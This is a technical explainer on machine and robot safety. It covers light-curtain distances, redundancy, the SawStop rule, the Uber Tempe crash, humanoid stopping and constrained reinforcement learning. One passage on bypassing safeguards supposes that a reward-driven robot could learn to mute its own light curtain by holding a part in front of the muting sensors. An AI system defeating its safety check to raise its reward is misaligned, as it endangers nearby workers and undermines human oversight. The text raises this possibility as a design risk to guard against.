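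The area a sensor covers matters as much as the type of sensor. A laser scanner at ankle height can detect someone standing at the bench, but not that she is leaning forward with her face near the gripper. A capacitive skin can detect her face only if it covers that part of the arm, and its range is too short for a fast arm to stop in time. Designers therefore often use a scanner or light curtain to detect people approaching, and another safeguard, such as a contact force limit, for the last few centimetres.

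### Redundancy, self-diagnosis and performance levels

Any part of the chain can fail. The contacts of a contactor, the heavy switch that connects motors to their supply, can weld together and keep it from opening. Designers put two contactors in series so that either can cut the power. But if one welds shut unnoticed, only the other can cut it. The safety controller therefore checks after each stop that both contactors opened, and prevents a restart if one did not. It also checks that the duplicate signals from the curtain agree.

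A calculation with invented figures shows how much this gains. Let each of two channels fail dangerously at a rate λ of one in a million hours, and let the controller test both every τ = 24 hours. One channel or the other fails at a rate of 2λ. The fault then lies undiscovered for τ/2 on average, and the remaining channel fails in that time with probability λτ/2. The rate at which both are out of action is

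2λ × λτ/2 = λ²τ = 2.4 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour.

This assumes that the two channels fail independently, but heat, a voltage surge or a design error can disable both at once. In one calculation, Ding and colleagues conservatively assume that 10% of a channel's failures have such shared causes. Here, that would give shared failures a rate of 0.1λ, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, about 4,000 times the rate at which both channels fail independently. A third identical channel would hardly reduce this rate, but a different kind of sensor might, because the same fault is less likely to affect both kinds.

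ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems, rates these systems by performance level. Engineers determine the structure of each part of the system, its average time to dangerous failure, the share of dangerous failures that self-tests detect (its diagnostic coverage) and its resistance to common-cause failures, in which one event disables several components. From these they calculate a rate of dangerous failures per hour. The rate must be below one in 10,000 hours for level a, one in a million hours for level d and one in 10 million hours for level e.

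Ding and colleagues quote a Siemens reference design for an emergency stop at level e, so certified parts can evidently meet the highest level. The stop button and its monitoring wiring account for 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ dangerous failures per hour, and the controller with its input and output modules accounts for 5.00 × 10⁻⁹. Together that is one dangerous failure in about 170 million hours, not counting the contactors.

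These figures cover only equipment failures, not cases where every component works as designed and the sensor still misses a person. Such misses are the main weakness of a learned detector. If people approach the arm *n* times an hour and the detector misses each approach with probability *q*, it misses *nq* people an hour. At ten approaches an hour, a detector that catches 99.9% of them misses one person every 100 hours. To match the upper limit of level d, it could miss no more than one approach in 10 million.

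Such a figure is hard to prove by trial. To show with 95% confidence that *q* is below one in 10 million, testers would need about 30 million approaches without a miss, or about 340 years of continuous testing at one bench. Scores on photograph datasets do not shorten this much, because a detector with a low miss rate per image may still miss the same person in every frame as she approaches. The clothing or posture that hid her in the first frame hides her in the next. Two cameras running the same network have the same blind spots, so they are not independent channels either.

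A learned detector is still useful as an extra trigger for stopping, because it may pick up a head above the scanner's plane. But like the model that judges written rules, it should only be able to add stops and slowdowns. A light curtain or scanner with a known performance level should control whether the arm may move at all.

### How far away the curtain must stand

A curtain that stops the arm in 0.3 seconds protects nobody if a hand can reach the arm in 0.2. ISO 13855 therefore sets a minimum distance *S* between the curtain and the danger:

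*S* = *KT* + *C*.

*K* is the speed at which a person approaches and *T* is the time from detection to standstill, so *KT* is how far the person moves while the arm is stopping. *C* allows for any part of the body, such as the fingers, that passes between the beams before one detects it. For a vertical curtain that reliably detects objects of diameter *d*, up to 40 mm, the long-established rule is *C* = 8(*d* − 14) in millimetres. A 30 mm curtain therefore gives *C* = 8 × 16 = 128 mm.

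According to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, the current edition sets *K* at 2,000 mm/s for arms and hands and 1,600 mm/s for walking. The designer tries the higher value first. For the bench arm,

*S* = 2,000 × 0.3 + 128 = 728 mm.

If the answer exceeds 500 mm, the designer may use 1,600 mm/s instead, because someone that far away must also move her body to reach the arm:

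*S* = 1,600 × 0.3 + 128 = 608 mm.

The distance must be at least 500 mm even when calculated with the lower speed. If the arm stopped in 0.2 seconds, the first calculation would give 528 mm and the second 448 mm, so the curtain would have to stand 500 mm away.

The current edition, from November 2024, writes the formula as *S* = *KT* + *D*DS + *Z*. *D*DS replaces *C*, and the designer must use the largest supplement that applies. *Z* covers factors such as measurement error and brakes that weaken with age. The bench result remains 608 mm only if *D*DS is still 128 mm and *Z* is zero. Pilz reports new supplements and new limits for vertical curtains, so an engineer should look up these values rather than reuse an old calculation.

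ISO (2024) does not cover ejected objects or safeguards used only to sense that someone is present. A curtain at the 608 mm distance does not protect people from a metal part that flies out of the gripper.

Pilz explains that engineers measuring *T* must use the longest of ten stops. If the arm later learns to swing faster or carry heavier parts, it will take longer to stop than it did in those trials. If *T* grows from 0.3 to 0.4 seconds, the curtain is 160 mm too close, although nothing visible has changed. Engineers should therefore measure *T* at the highest speed, heaviest load and worst posture that the arm's fixed limits allow, even if the current policy never uses them.

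### Slowing down as a person comes closer

A curtain gives a yes-or-no answer, so the arm runs at full speed until it stops dead. In speed and separation monitoring, one of the four methods in ISO/TS 15066, a sensor keeps measuring the distance to the nearest person and the arm slows as she approaches. The controller must keep that distance above

*S*p = *S*h + *S*r + *S*s + *C* + *Z*d + *Z*r.

- *S*h is how far the person moves before the arm is still. It equals *v*h(*T*r + *T*s), where *v*h is her speed towards the arm, *T*r the time before braking starts and *T*s the braking time. If the system does not measure her speed, it assumes 1.6 m/s.
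- *S*r is how far the arm moves before braking starts, *v*r*T*r at arm speed *v*r.
- *S*s is how far it moves while braking, *v*r²/2*a* at a steady deceleration *a*.
- *C* is again how far a body part can enter the sensing field before the sensor detects it.
- *Z*d and *Z*r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

This example assumes that the sensor and controller take 0.1 seconds and that the arm brakes at 5 m/s². It also assumes 200 mm for *C*, 100 mm for *Z*d and 20 mm for *Z*r, which add up to 320 mm at any speed.

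| Arm speed | Person moves (*S*h) | Arm moves before braking (*S*r) | Arm moves while braking (*S*s) | Fixed allowances | Required distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 480 mm | 100 mm | 100 mm | 320 mm | 1,000 mm |
| 0.5 m/s | 320 mm | 50 mm | 25 mm | 320 mm | 715 mm |
| 0.25 m/s | 240 mm | 25 mm | 6 mm | 320 mm | 591 mm |
| Almost 0 | 160 mm | 0 | 0 | 320 mm | 480 mm |

A controller uses the relation in reverse to find the highest speed that the current distance allows. With the worker 800 mm away, that is 0.66 m/s. A good learned policy will plan its own slowdown, because the safety controller stops the arm whenever it exceeds the permitted speed.

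The arm has to stand still when a person is closer than 480 mm, so to hand someone a part it must switch to the contact limits of the previous section for the last half metre. The 480 mm comes entirely from the sensor's delay, blind margin and error, so only better sensing, not a faster arm or stronger brakes, would let people and robots work closer together under this method.

ISO 13855 now has a similar calculation. The British Standards Institution's notice of the new edition, *Safety of machinery* (2024), lists a dynamic separation distance for mobile machines when the direction of a person's approach is unknown. Pilz's version adds a term *S*M for the machine's movement. For an arm at a steady 1 m/s, this term gives the same 200 mm as the two robot terms in the first row of the table.

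If the arm is still speeding up when the person appears, Pilz's formula includes the extra distance it travels before braking. But the arm also starts braking at a higher speed, which adds a further distance equal to the product of its acceleration, the response time and the braking time. The formula as Pilz prints it has no term for this further distance, so an engineer should check the text of the standard before using the formula for an accelerating machine.

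### Stopping on contact: the table saw

Sharp tools have no usable speed limit, as discussed in the previous section. The same is true of a table saw, whose spinning blade sticks up through a flat table. The blade also can't be kept away from the user, who pushes wood into it by hand. The American company SawStop sells saws that stop when the blade touches skin.

A SawStop table saw puts a small electrical signal on the blade and monitors it. Wood barely affects the signal, but the human body absorbs part of it because it has capacitance, the ability to store charge. When the signal drops, the electronics release a spring-loaded aluminium brake held back by a fuse. The brake jams into the teeth, the motor loses power, and the blade's momentum carries it below the table. SawStop's *Our Patented Active Injury Mitigation (AIM) SAFETY TECHNOLOGY* gives a time of under 5 milliseconds for the whole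 sequence, during which a finger moving at 1 m/s travels less than 5 mm. The user then has to replace the brake cartridge, and also the blade if the stop damaged it.

A robot arm could not easily copy the saw's method. At 1 m/s, the bench arm in the example above travels 200 mm between detection and standstill, so if it reacted only on contact, it would push the worker's hand that far. Contact detection works on the saw because the blade is light and the owner accepts losing some parts at every stop.

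The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) tested the idea for a proposed rule. *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) describes how staff drove a conductive rubber probe, with a circuit that imitated a human body, into spinning blades at 1 m/s. In 11 runs, a SawStop saw cut between 1.5 and 2.8 mm deep. A rival saw from Bosch, which pulled its blade down with an explosive charge, cut between 1.8 and 2.5 mm. The proposed limit was 3.5 mm. This is the 4 mm boundary that research had set between simple and complex finger cuts, minus 0.5 mm for the outer skin that the probe lacked.

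The depth of cut rose linearly with hand speed. An industry group therefore wanted tests at higher speeds, but the CPSC considered them redundant, citing data that hands seldom reach even 0.4 m/s in these accidents. The data came from Stephen Gass, one of the SawStop petitioners for the rule. ISO 13855 assumes 2 m/s for a reaching hand. If depth grows in proportion to speed, a 2.5 mm cut at 1 m/s becomes 5 mm at 2 m/s, beyond the boundary. The CPSC conceded that a hand dragged into the blade by kickback might still need surgery, though probably not an amputation.

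Evidence from real workshops supports the same conclusion, but it is weaker than it looks. SawStop gave the CPSC data on more than 7,000 activations, none of which involved a severe injury. A list of activations leaves out accidents in which the system failed to activate, and the company had an interest in the result. The CPSC assumed 90% effectiveness in its cost estimates and found that the rule's benefits would still cover its costs at 70%.

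Metal, carbon fibre and mirrored acrylic will usually trigger SawStop's brake, and very wet wood may too. The user manual describes a Bypass Mode that temporarily disables the brake for cutting such materials. For wet wood, SawStop suggests making a test cut in this mode and watching for a red light that flashes if the material conducts. The brake does not protect the person making that cut. A robot that handled metal parts all day would have the same problem with any sensor that recognises skin by its electrical properties, because the parts would register as skin.

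The rule never took effect. SawStop's founders had petitioned for one in 2003, and the CPSC made formal proposals in 2017 and 2023. It estimated annual net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion, but expected the cheapest saws to more than double in price, to $400 or more. In August 2025, the CPSC announced that it would drop this rule and others, and its acting chairman spoke of unnecessary costs and reduced competition. The commission formally withdrew the proposed rule on 29 September 2025. In the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, it stated that it does not intend to issue a final rule and would have to publish a new proposal if it returned to the subject.

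The proposal set a maximum depth of cut and left the method open, so CPSC, under its new leadership, overstated the requirement when it described the proposal as a mandate for one company's patented technology. The fear of a monopoly still had a basis, because a 2017 trade ruling had barred Bosch from importing its saw for infringing SawStop's patents. ENR's *Trump Administration Drops Planned Consumer Table Saw Safety Rule* reports that one key patent runs until 2033, and that SawStop had promised to release it to the public if the rule became final. The National Consumers League, a campaign group, opposed dropping the rule and cited 4,000 amputations a year, according to Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’*.

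### How people switch off their own protection

Blade guards provide better evidence than Bypass Mode of how users treat a safeguard that gets in their way. Since 2010 the voluntary US standard has required a guard that users can take off in sections for awkward cuts. The CPSC found no decline in injuries between 2010 and 2021, with around 30,000 hospital-treated cases in most years. Saw manufacturers examined 299 accidents and found that 35% involved saws with the new guards, and that more than half of those users had removed the guard before the injury. A CPSC study of accidents in 2017 suggested that saws with the new guards were safer, but the commission gave more weight to the lack of a trend in injuries.

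Factory safeguards can also be bypassed, and some designs include a way to do it. Muting is the automatic, temporary suspension of a safeguard so that material can pass. At a conveyor, extra sensors recognise a pallet and make the controller ignore the light curtain until the pallet has gone through. A person who walks in beside the pallet also gets through without stopping the machine. Operators may also keep the muting sensors covered, or leave a bypass on after the job that needed it.

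To limit bypassing, designers can make each bypass expire automatically, require a key for it, and restrict the machine to very low speed while it is active. They should also find out why people want to bypass the safeguard, since one that keeps stopping the machine for no reason gives people nearby a reason to disable it. Training can likewise favor disabling the safeguard if a learning robot's reward depends on output, because each stop lowers the reward. Muting sensors should be placed where the arm cannot trigger them, or the robot may learn to mute the safeguard by holding a part in front of them.

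### The Uber crash in Tempe

Designers can also defeat a stop by delaying it to avoid false alarms. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car running the company's own automated driving system killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's records.

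| Seconds before impact | How the system classified her | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | Nothing |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, stationary | Nothing |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then repeatedly unknown object and vehicle | Nothing |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, stationary, not in the car's path | Nothing |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
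| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Began a one-second suppression of braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Sounded an alert and began to slow gently |

The sensors detected the woman in good time as she walked steadily across the road, and none of them reported a fault. The error was in the software between detection and braking. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it treated her as stationary. It also treated all unknown objects as stationary. As a result, the system kept tracking her but did not predict that she would enter the car's lane.

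The car still had room to stop 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was about 74 metres away and travelling at 20 m/s. The system could brake at up to 7 m/s², with deceleration increasing by no more than 5 m/s² each second, so a full stop would have taken about 42 metres. A light curtain would have done better at this one task because it reacts to anything that breaks a beam, without having to classify it.

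When the system recognised the emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the operator to act. Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced this delay, which it called action suppression, because false alarms might cause violent and needless manoeuvres. The operator received no alert when the delay began. When it ended, the maximum braking the system was permitted to apply could no longer prevent the collision, and Uber had not designed the system to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

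The car also had Volvo's factory-fitted collision avoidance, but this was off whenever Uber's system was driving. The only remaining safeguard was the operator, who was watching a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road, and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing causes. Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars and rarely checked what the remaining one was doing. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed, and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when a collision was unavoidable.

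Any delay added to filter out false alarms counts toward *T*. If the bench arm waited one second to confirm that it had detected a real hand, *T* would rise from 0.3 to 1.3 seconds, and the curtain would have to stand 2,208 mm away instead of 608 mm. A camera system that waits for three more frames, at 30 frames a second, adds 160 mm to the required distance. A designer without that much floor space has to remove the causes of the false alarms or accept the needless stops.

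## Stopping a robot that falls when its power is cut

The protective stop at the bench ends with the arm's motors off and its brakes on. The arm then stays where it is, even if every computer in the factory fails. But a two-legged robot stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance, so cutting the power makes it fall, possibly onto the person the stop is meant to protect.

### Stop categories and the fail-passive gap

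IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Category 0 cuts the power immediately. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop, then cuts the power. Category 2 uses the motors to stop the machine and leaves them powered. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, each joint of the company's arms brakes as fast as it can in a Category 0 stop, so the arm may leave its planned path.

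These arms make a Category 0 stop when they exceed a safety limit or when the safety part of the control system develops a fault. This stop is for cases in which the controller is no longer reliable, and a walking robot has no equivalent. Locking a humanoid's joints does not help either, because the robot would become a standing pendulum and fall over uncontrollably, according to *AI-SafeHumanRobot*, a project description from the German university RPTU.

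Digit 5, a humanoid that the American company Agility Robotics announced in September 2026, weighs 129 kg and stands 1.81 m tall, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. If its centre of mass is halfway up, toppling releases roughly 129 × 9.81 × 0.905 ≈ 1,145 joules. Under the contact model for the bench arm, a brief blow to the chest may deliver at most 280² / (2 × 25,000) ≈ 1.6 joules. The total energy of the fall is about 700 times that limit, though only part of it would go into a person underneath.

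Machine safety standards assume that a machine is safe without power, a property known as fail-passive. A walking robot's safe state is standing balanced, which requires power, sensors and a working balance controller. Ding and colleagues call this mismatch the fail-passive gap. On many humanoids the balance controller is a learned policy, so a safe stop depends on the kind of component that engineers keep out of a robot arm's stopping chain.

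### A certified chain with an uncertified end

In August 2026, the Siemens team set out to find how much of a humanoid's stop function can already be certified. Their Unitree G1 worked in an area of 3 by 1.5 m. The conveyor closed off most of the perimeter, and a certified light curtain guarded the open side. A certified safety controller monitored the curtain and an emergency stop button. The controller's radio link to the robot used PROFIsafe, a protocol that numbers and checks each message, with a watchdog timer that halts the robot if the link fails.

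A program on the G1's ordinary Linux computer, which has no safety rating, received the command and told the robot's own walking policy to halt and stand. Established methods therefore cover the chain as far as the radio link, but they do not cover the receiving program or the policy that keeps the robot standing.

In the Siemens reference design from the previous section, two monitored contactors cut the power at this point. Their rate of dangerous failure is 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ per hour under ISO 13849-1, or 7.30 × 10⁻⁹ under IEC 62061, a parallel standard. The whole chain, including the contactors, has a rate of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ per hour under ISO 13849-1, or one dangerous failure in about 136 million hours.

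The G1 has no contactors in this role, and nobody has established a failure rate for the software that replaces them. The chain's failure rate is the sum of its stages' rates, so it hasn't been established either. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the curtain stops the robot once an hour and the robot falls in one stop out of 1,000. The robot would then fall 10⁻³ times per hour, more than 100,000 times the reference chain's total failure rate, however good the curtain and the safety controller were.

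Even the G1's stop category is uncertain. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare its halt to Category 1, but they have not verified whether or when the robot's power goes off. A robot that stays standing under power better fits the definition of Category 2.

### How far away people must stay

Ding and colleagues also published how long each stage takes and whether they measured that time, configured it or took it from a data sheet.

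| Stage | Time | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain detects a person | 11 ms | Data sheet |
| Input module passes the signal on | 4–10 ms | Configured |
| Safety controller runs its program | 15–40 ms | Measured |
| Radio carries the command | 30–39 ms | Measured |
| Longest radio delay before the watchdog timer acts | 192 ms | Configured |
| Robot receives the command | 5–20 ms | Measured |
| Robot comes to a standstill | 300–1,000 ms | Measured from video |

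With the measured radio delay, the upper values add up to 1.12 seconds, which the paper rounds to 1.1 seconds and calls the worst case. But the watchdog allows a delay of up to 192 ms, which would bring the total to 1.27 seconds.

The ISO 13855 formula converts these times into distances. At a walking speed of 1,600 mm/s, a person covers 1.8 m in 1.12 seconds and 2.0 m in 1.27 seconds. Ding and colleagues do not report these distances, which are calculated here from the paper's table and leave out the allowance for reaching between the beams. Both distances exceed the cell's shorter side of 1.5 m, so a curtain along a long side would be too close to a robot anywhere inside.

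The robot may also be walking towards the person. At 0.5 m/s it could cover up to 0.64 m in 1.27 seconds if it barely slowed until the end. Ding and colleagues therefore restricted the robot's speed and the points it could walk to. The G1 is not the only legged robot that needs this much room to stop. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* tells users of a legged robot to assume a stopping distance of about 1 m on flat ground and more on slopes.

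A robot arm's motion is no longer dangerous once the arm has stopped, so the formula needs only the stopping time. If a humanoid loses its balance at the end of a stop, its head and arms can land a full body length from its feet. Designers should add that length to the separation distance until someone has shown that the robot reliably stays upright.

### The twelve trials

The team tested four ways the robot could lose contact with the safety controller: switching off the radio access point, disconnecting its antenna, unplugging its network cable and stopping the safety controller's processor. They ran each test three times, and in all 12 trials the G1 came to a balanced stand in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds.

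The watchdog limit and the longest stopping time add up to 1.19 seconds, so the slowest trial went slightly over the paper's budget, although the paper describes these times as matching it. Twelve trials are also too few to rule out frequent falls. If the G1 fell in 22% of such stops, it would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 12 without a fall.

An earlier version of Digit failed more dangerously. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* reports that the company's third-generation robot had a safety controller outside its body and would fall if communication broke down. A humanoid under positive control has to carry the equipment that reacts to a missing signal, along with everything it needs to balance.

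The Siemens team planned 20 to 30 trials for each of eight situations, including a person entering while the robot walked, picked up a cube or put one down. They report a range of stopping times, but not how many stops succeeded in those situations. They left three questions to a later study: how often false alarms occur, what effect lost radio messages have, and how stopping distance varies with walking speed.

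### Stopping in mid-step

The long stopping time comes partly from the mechanics of walking. A robot with one foot in the air usually has to put that foot down in the right place, called the capture point, before it can stand still. When both feet are on the ground, the robot has a wide base and can slow down quickly.

In the simplest model, the robot's whole mass sits at a constant height *z* on a weightless leg. When the mass is a horizontal distance *x* from the foot, gravity accelerates it away from the foot at *gx*/*z*. A body approaching the foot at speed *v* therefore comes to rest directly above it if

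½ *v*² = ½ (*g*/*z*) *x*², so *x* = *v*√(*z*/*g*).

A robot walking at 1 m/s with its centre of mass 0.7 m above the ground must place its foot 0.27 m ahead of that centre to stop. At 3 m/s the distance is 0.80 m, which a robot of that size may be unable to reach in time.

Ding and colleagues point out that a protective stop can itself make the robot fall if it is too abrupt for the balance controller to correct. They recommend basing the separation distance on the slowest stop that begins while the robot is on one foot. Their range of 0.3 to 1.0 seconds does not distinguish stops by the phase of the step, so it is unclear whether one second covers the worst case.

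### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

If a robot can stop safely from some states and not from others, it could keep to the first kind. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to tell them apart. For a robot in state *x*, the network estimates

*V*(*x*) is the probability that a robot that begins to stop in state *x* will reach a stable standing pose within a set time without falling, colliding or overextending a joint.

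When the estimate drops below a threshold, the monitor itself starts the stop while the robot can still stop safely.

To train the network, the team recorded a G1 as it took objects from a virtual conveyor and carried them away. An augmented-reality headset superimposed the conveyor on the real robot, so the robot could not damage itself by hitting it. The team then recreated the recorded states in a simulator, triggered a stop from each and recorded the outcome. Most states were easy to judge, so in later rounds they took more samples near the states the network had misjudged.

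With this targeted sampling and about 7,300 examples, the monitor recognised 87.9% of the unsafe states in simulation, compared with 78.3% for one trained on a similar number of evenly spaced examples. On five new runs of the real robot, the monitor recognised 94.1% of the unsafe states but would have raised a false alarm in 30.0% of the safe ones.

The prediction also depends on floor friction. In a simulation with higher friction than in the monitor's training, the share of unsafe states it detected fell from 88.8% to 74.7%. The robot's feet gripped the floor instead of slipping a little, and the robot tipped over the edges of its feet.

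In most of the unsafe stops, the robot's arms hit something while moving into the stopping pose. The robot did not fall, and its legs were usually still. The stopping controller had no information about its surroundings, so the arms could hit a person leaning in to help as well as a conveyor.

Sun and colleagues adjusted the threshold until the monitor recognised 99.4% of unsafe states in simulation, but it then accepted only 62% of safe ones. They argued that an accuracy above 99% satisfies safety integrity level 2, a reliability grade roughly equal to performance level d. That does not follow, because the grade limits dangerous failures per hour, not the percentage of simulated states that a monitor misjudges. Three of the four Siemens researchers behind the G1 cell co-authored the monitor paper, and they concede in their later study that such a monitor does not by itself provide a certifiable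 argument.

In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) let the robot choose between stopping and falling. They trained a stopping policy for the G1 and two networks that predict whether it will work. One estimates the probability of success, and the other how close the body is to a fall. The robot attempts the stop only if both estimates have been favorable for the last five readings, which span a tenth of a second. Otherwise its motors just damp the joints as it falls.

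The stopping policy succeeded in 96.4% of 179,650 simulated trials that started from recorded human movements. It performed well at speeds below 2 m/s and reached its limit between 2 and 3 m/s. In a separate simulated test, 797 of 16,161 stops would have failed, and the two networks wrongly approved 31 of them. They also rejected 1,491 stops that would have succeeded. A robot that tried to stop only when the networks approved would therefore have fallen 2,288 times, almost three times as often as one that always tried to stop. This may reduce damage to the robot, but it is worse for a person standing beside it unless a damped fall is much gentler than a failed stop, which the test did not measure.

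The researchers also tested stops on a real G1 robot at the riskiest moments of five movements. The robot failed in 28 of 30 attempts to stop during the hardest movement and in 3 of 30 during the easiest. The researchers had not recorded its posture, so they inferred these failures from the readings of the networks under test.

Both monitors predict the behaviour of one particular stopping controller. If an update changes how the robot balances, the old predictions no longer apply, even if the robot's tasks stay the same. The stopping controller should therefore stay unchanged while the robot learns other skills, and engineers should retrain and retest the monitor whenever they replace the controller.

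### Sitting down, wheels and softer falls

A robot can also move to a posture that needs no active balancing. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Digit 5 can stop or sit when people come near, and Türkiye Gazetesi's *İnsan yaklaşınca irkilen robot tanıtıldı* adds that it can sit with its motors off. If the seated posture is stable without power, this is a true Category 1 stop, and the robot needs its balance controller only while lowering itself, though it still has no safe response if the controller fails during that movement. Agility plans to give customers early access in the first half of 2027, so evidence from ordinary workplaces will take time.

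A wheeled robot stays upright when its power is cut only if its base is stable without active control. ISO's draft standard for robots that need active control to stay balanced covers some wheeled robots. Even a stable base can tip if it brakes too hard. If the centre of mass is at height *h* and a horizontal distance *b* behind the front wheels, tipping starts at a deceleration of about *gb*/*h*. With *b* = 0.25 m and *h* = 0.8 m, that is 3 m/s², and lifting a heavy box lowers the limit. If braking stays within the limit, an engineer can cut the power and apply the brakes as on a fixed arm. For work on a level factory floor, this is a strong reason to prefer wheels to legs.

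Making a legged robot smaller reduces the harm from a fall but does not eliminate it. The same calculation shows that a 35 kg robot 1.3 m tall releases about 220 joules when it topples, which is a fifth as much as Digit 5 but still 140 times the chest limit. A lighter robot also carries less. A load of 22.7 kg, the most that Digit 5 lifts repeatedly, adds another 220 joules if the robot drops it from 1 m.

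Controlled falling is the last resort, and most research on it aims to protect the robot. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) found that a G1 robot had higher accelerations and joint forces when its motors went limp than when it fell under active control. *SafeFall* (2025) combines a fall predictor with a learned protective policy, which reduced the peak contact force on a simulated robot by 68.3%. The robot often pulled in its legs to lower its hips, which should also help protect a bystander, but it also rotated and extended an arm to break its fall, and that arm could hit the bystander.

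To protect people, a falling robot has to account for where they are. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) leaves awareness of nearby objects to future work. *A multilayer reactive system for robots interacting with children with autism* (2016) mentions an earlier experiment in which NAO, a small humanoid, changed the direction of its fall to avoid people in front of it. In a crowded aisle, there may be no clear direction to fall, and a robot whose balance controller has failed may be unable to steer its fall at all.

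## Limiting harm while the robot is learning

Protective stops act when a person is already in danger. A learning robot may create that danger often, because it must try actions before it has data on their results. As the first section showed, subtracting a penalty from the reward for each injury does not prevent injuries if they are rare enough.

Suppose a shortcut gives the arm at the bench one extra unit of reward and adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of striking someone. A penalty of 5,000 for striking someone reduces the average reward by only 0.5, so the learner takes the shortcut. The penalty would have to exceed 10,000 for the shortcut to reduce the average reward overall.

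### Why a larger penalty can stall learning

A penalty of 20,000 raises the expected loss to 2 units, which should be enough to discourage the risk, but an untrained arm makes many more mistakes. Suppose that in simulation it completes half its reaches, earning one unit each, and hits the simulated worker in one reach out of 100. The average reach then scores 0.5 − 200 = −199.5, while an arm that stays still scores zero. The learner may therefore learn to stay still before it has practised enough to reach carefully.

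Large, rare penalties are also hard to learn from. About 90% of batches of 1,000 shortcuts contain no strike, which makes the shortcut look worth taking. The score of a single shortcut has a standard deviation of about 20,000 × √(1/10,000) = 200 units. To measure the true average score of −1 with a standard error of half a unit, the learner needs (200/0.5)² = 160,000 shortcuts, which would include about 16 strikes. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) likewise say in *CBF-RL* that when collisions are rare, the policy seldom encounters their consequences, and training becomes slow and unstable.

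### A budget for harm

Researchers therefore often keep harm separate from reward. They describe a reinforcement-learning task as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states, the actions, the rewards and the chance that each action leads from one state to another. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost, such as 1 for each contact with a person, and a budget *b*. In the form that Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out, the learner looks for the policy π that

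maximises *J*r(π) = E[Σ γᵗ *r*ₜ] while keeping *J*c(π) = E[Σ γᵗ *c*ₜ] ≤ *b*.

Here *r*ₜ and *c*ₜ are the reward and cost at step *t*, and E is the average over episodes. The discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later events count for less.

The budget limits only an average. If *b* is 0.01 contacts per episode and the arm performs 1,000 hand-overs a day, each one episode, a policy that hits the worker ten times a day satisfies the constraint. Discounting can allow even more contacts. With γ = 0.99, a contact at step 500 counts as 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0066 of a contact, so a policy that hits the worker at that step in every episode also stays within the budget.

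To enforce the budget, many algorithms use a Lagrange multiplier λ, a penalty weight that changes during training. OpenAI's adjustable collision penalty, described in the first section, works this way. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and calculate its average cost, *J*c.
2. Change the policy slightly in the direction that increases *J*r − λ*J*c.
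3. Replace λ with λ + α(*J*c − *b*), or with zero if the result is negative. The number α sets how fast λ reacts.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated household robot with this method in *SafeVLA*. They started λ at 0.001, set α to 0.035 and, for one task, allowed about 2.32 safety violations per episode. If the first batch averages 13.5 violations, λ rises to 0.001 + 0.035 × (13.5 − 2.32) ≈ 0.39. If the next batch averages 8, λ rises to about 0.59, which increases the penalty for each violation. Once the average falls to 1.9, below the allowed 2.32, λ drops slightly.

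The penalty thus eases whenever the robot is safer than the limit requires, and the learner can again trade some safety for reward. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the average cost usually fell below the limit within the first million of 15 million training steps. Until then the robot exceeded the limit, which would have mattered if it had been training among people.

### What each method guarantees

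Other algorithms are designed to control harm earlier in training or to attach a probability to the result. Their guarantees differ in what they cover and when they hold.

| Method | Guarantee | When it holds | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | None on the number of contacts | Never | – |
| Lagrangian update | Average cost within the budget | At convergence, if training converges | Conditions in use match those in training |
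| Constrained policy optimisation | Average cost near the budget | After each update during training | A first policy within the budget, small updates, accurate cost estimates |
| Safety critic | Chance of failure below a threshold | Throughout training on a new task | Accurate failure estimates, including for the new task |
| Seldonian algorithm | Average cost within the budget, with a stated probability such as 95% | For each policy it releases | Test data that represent later use |

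Constrained policy optimisation, an algorithm from 2017, searches only among policies close to the current one. From those whose estimated cost is within a set limit, it picks the one with the highest estimated reward. If none qualifies, it uses that update only to reduce cost. A proof bounds how far a policy can exceed the cost limit after an update, but the bound is loose because it contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 when the discount factor γ is 0.99. Even a cost limit of zero does not turn the method into a prohibition. Gu and colleagues warn that a zero limit can ruin the reward, while a loose one may not keep the robot safe as it learns.

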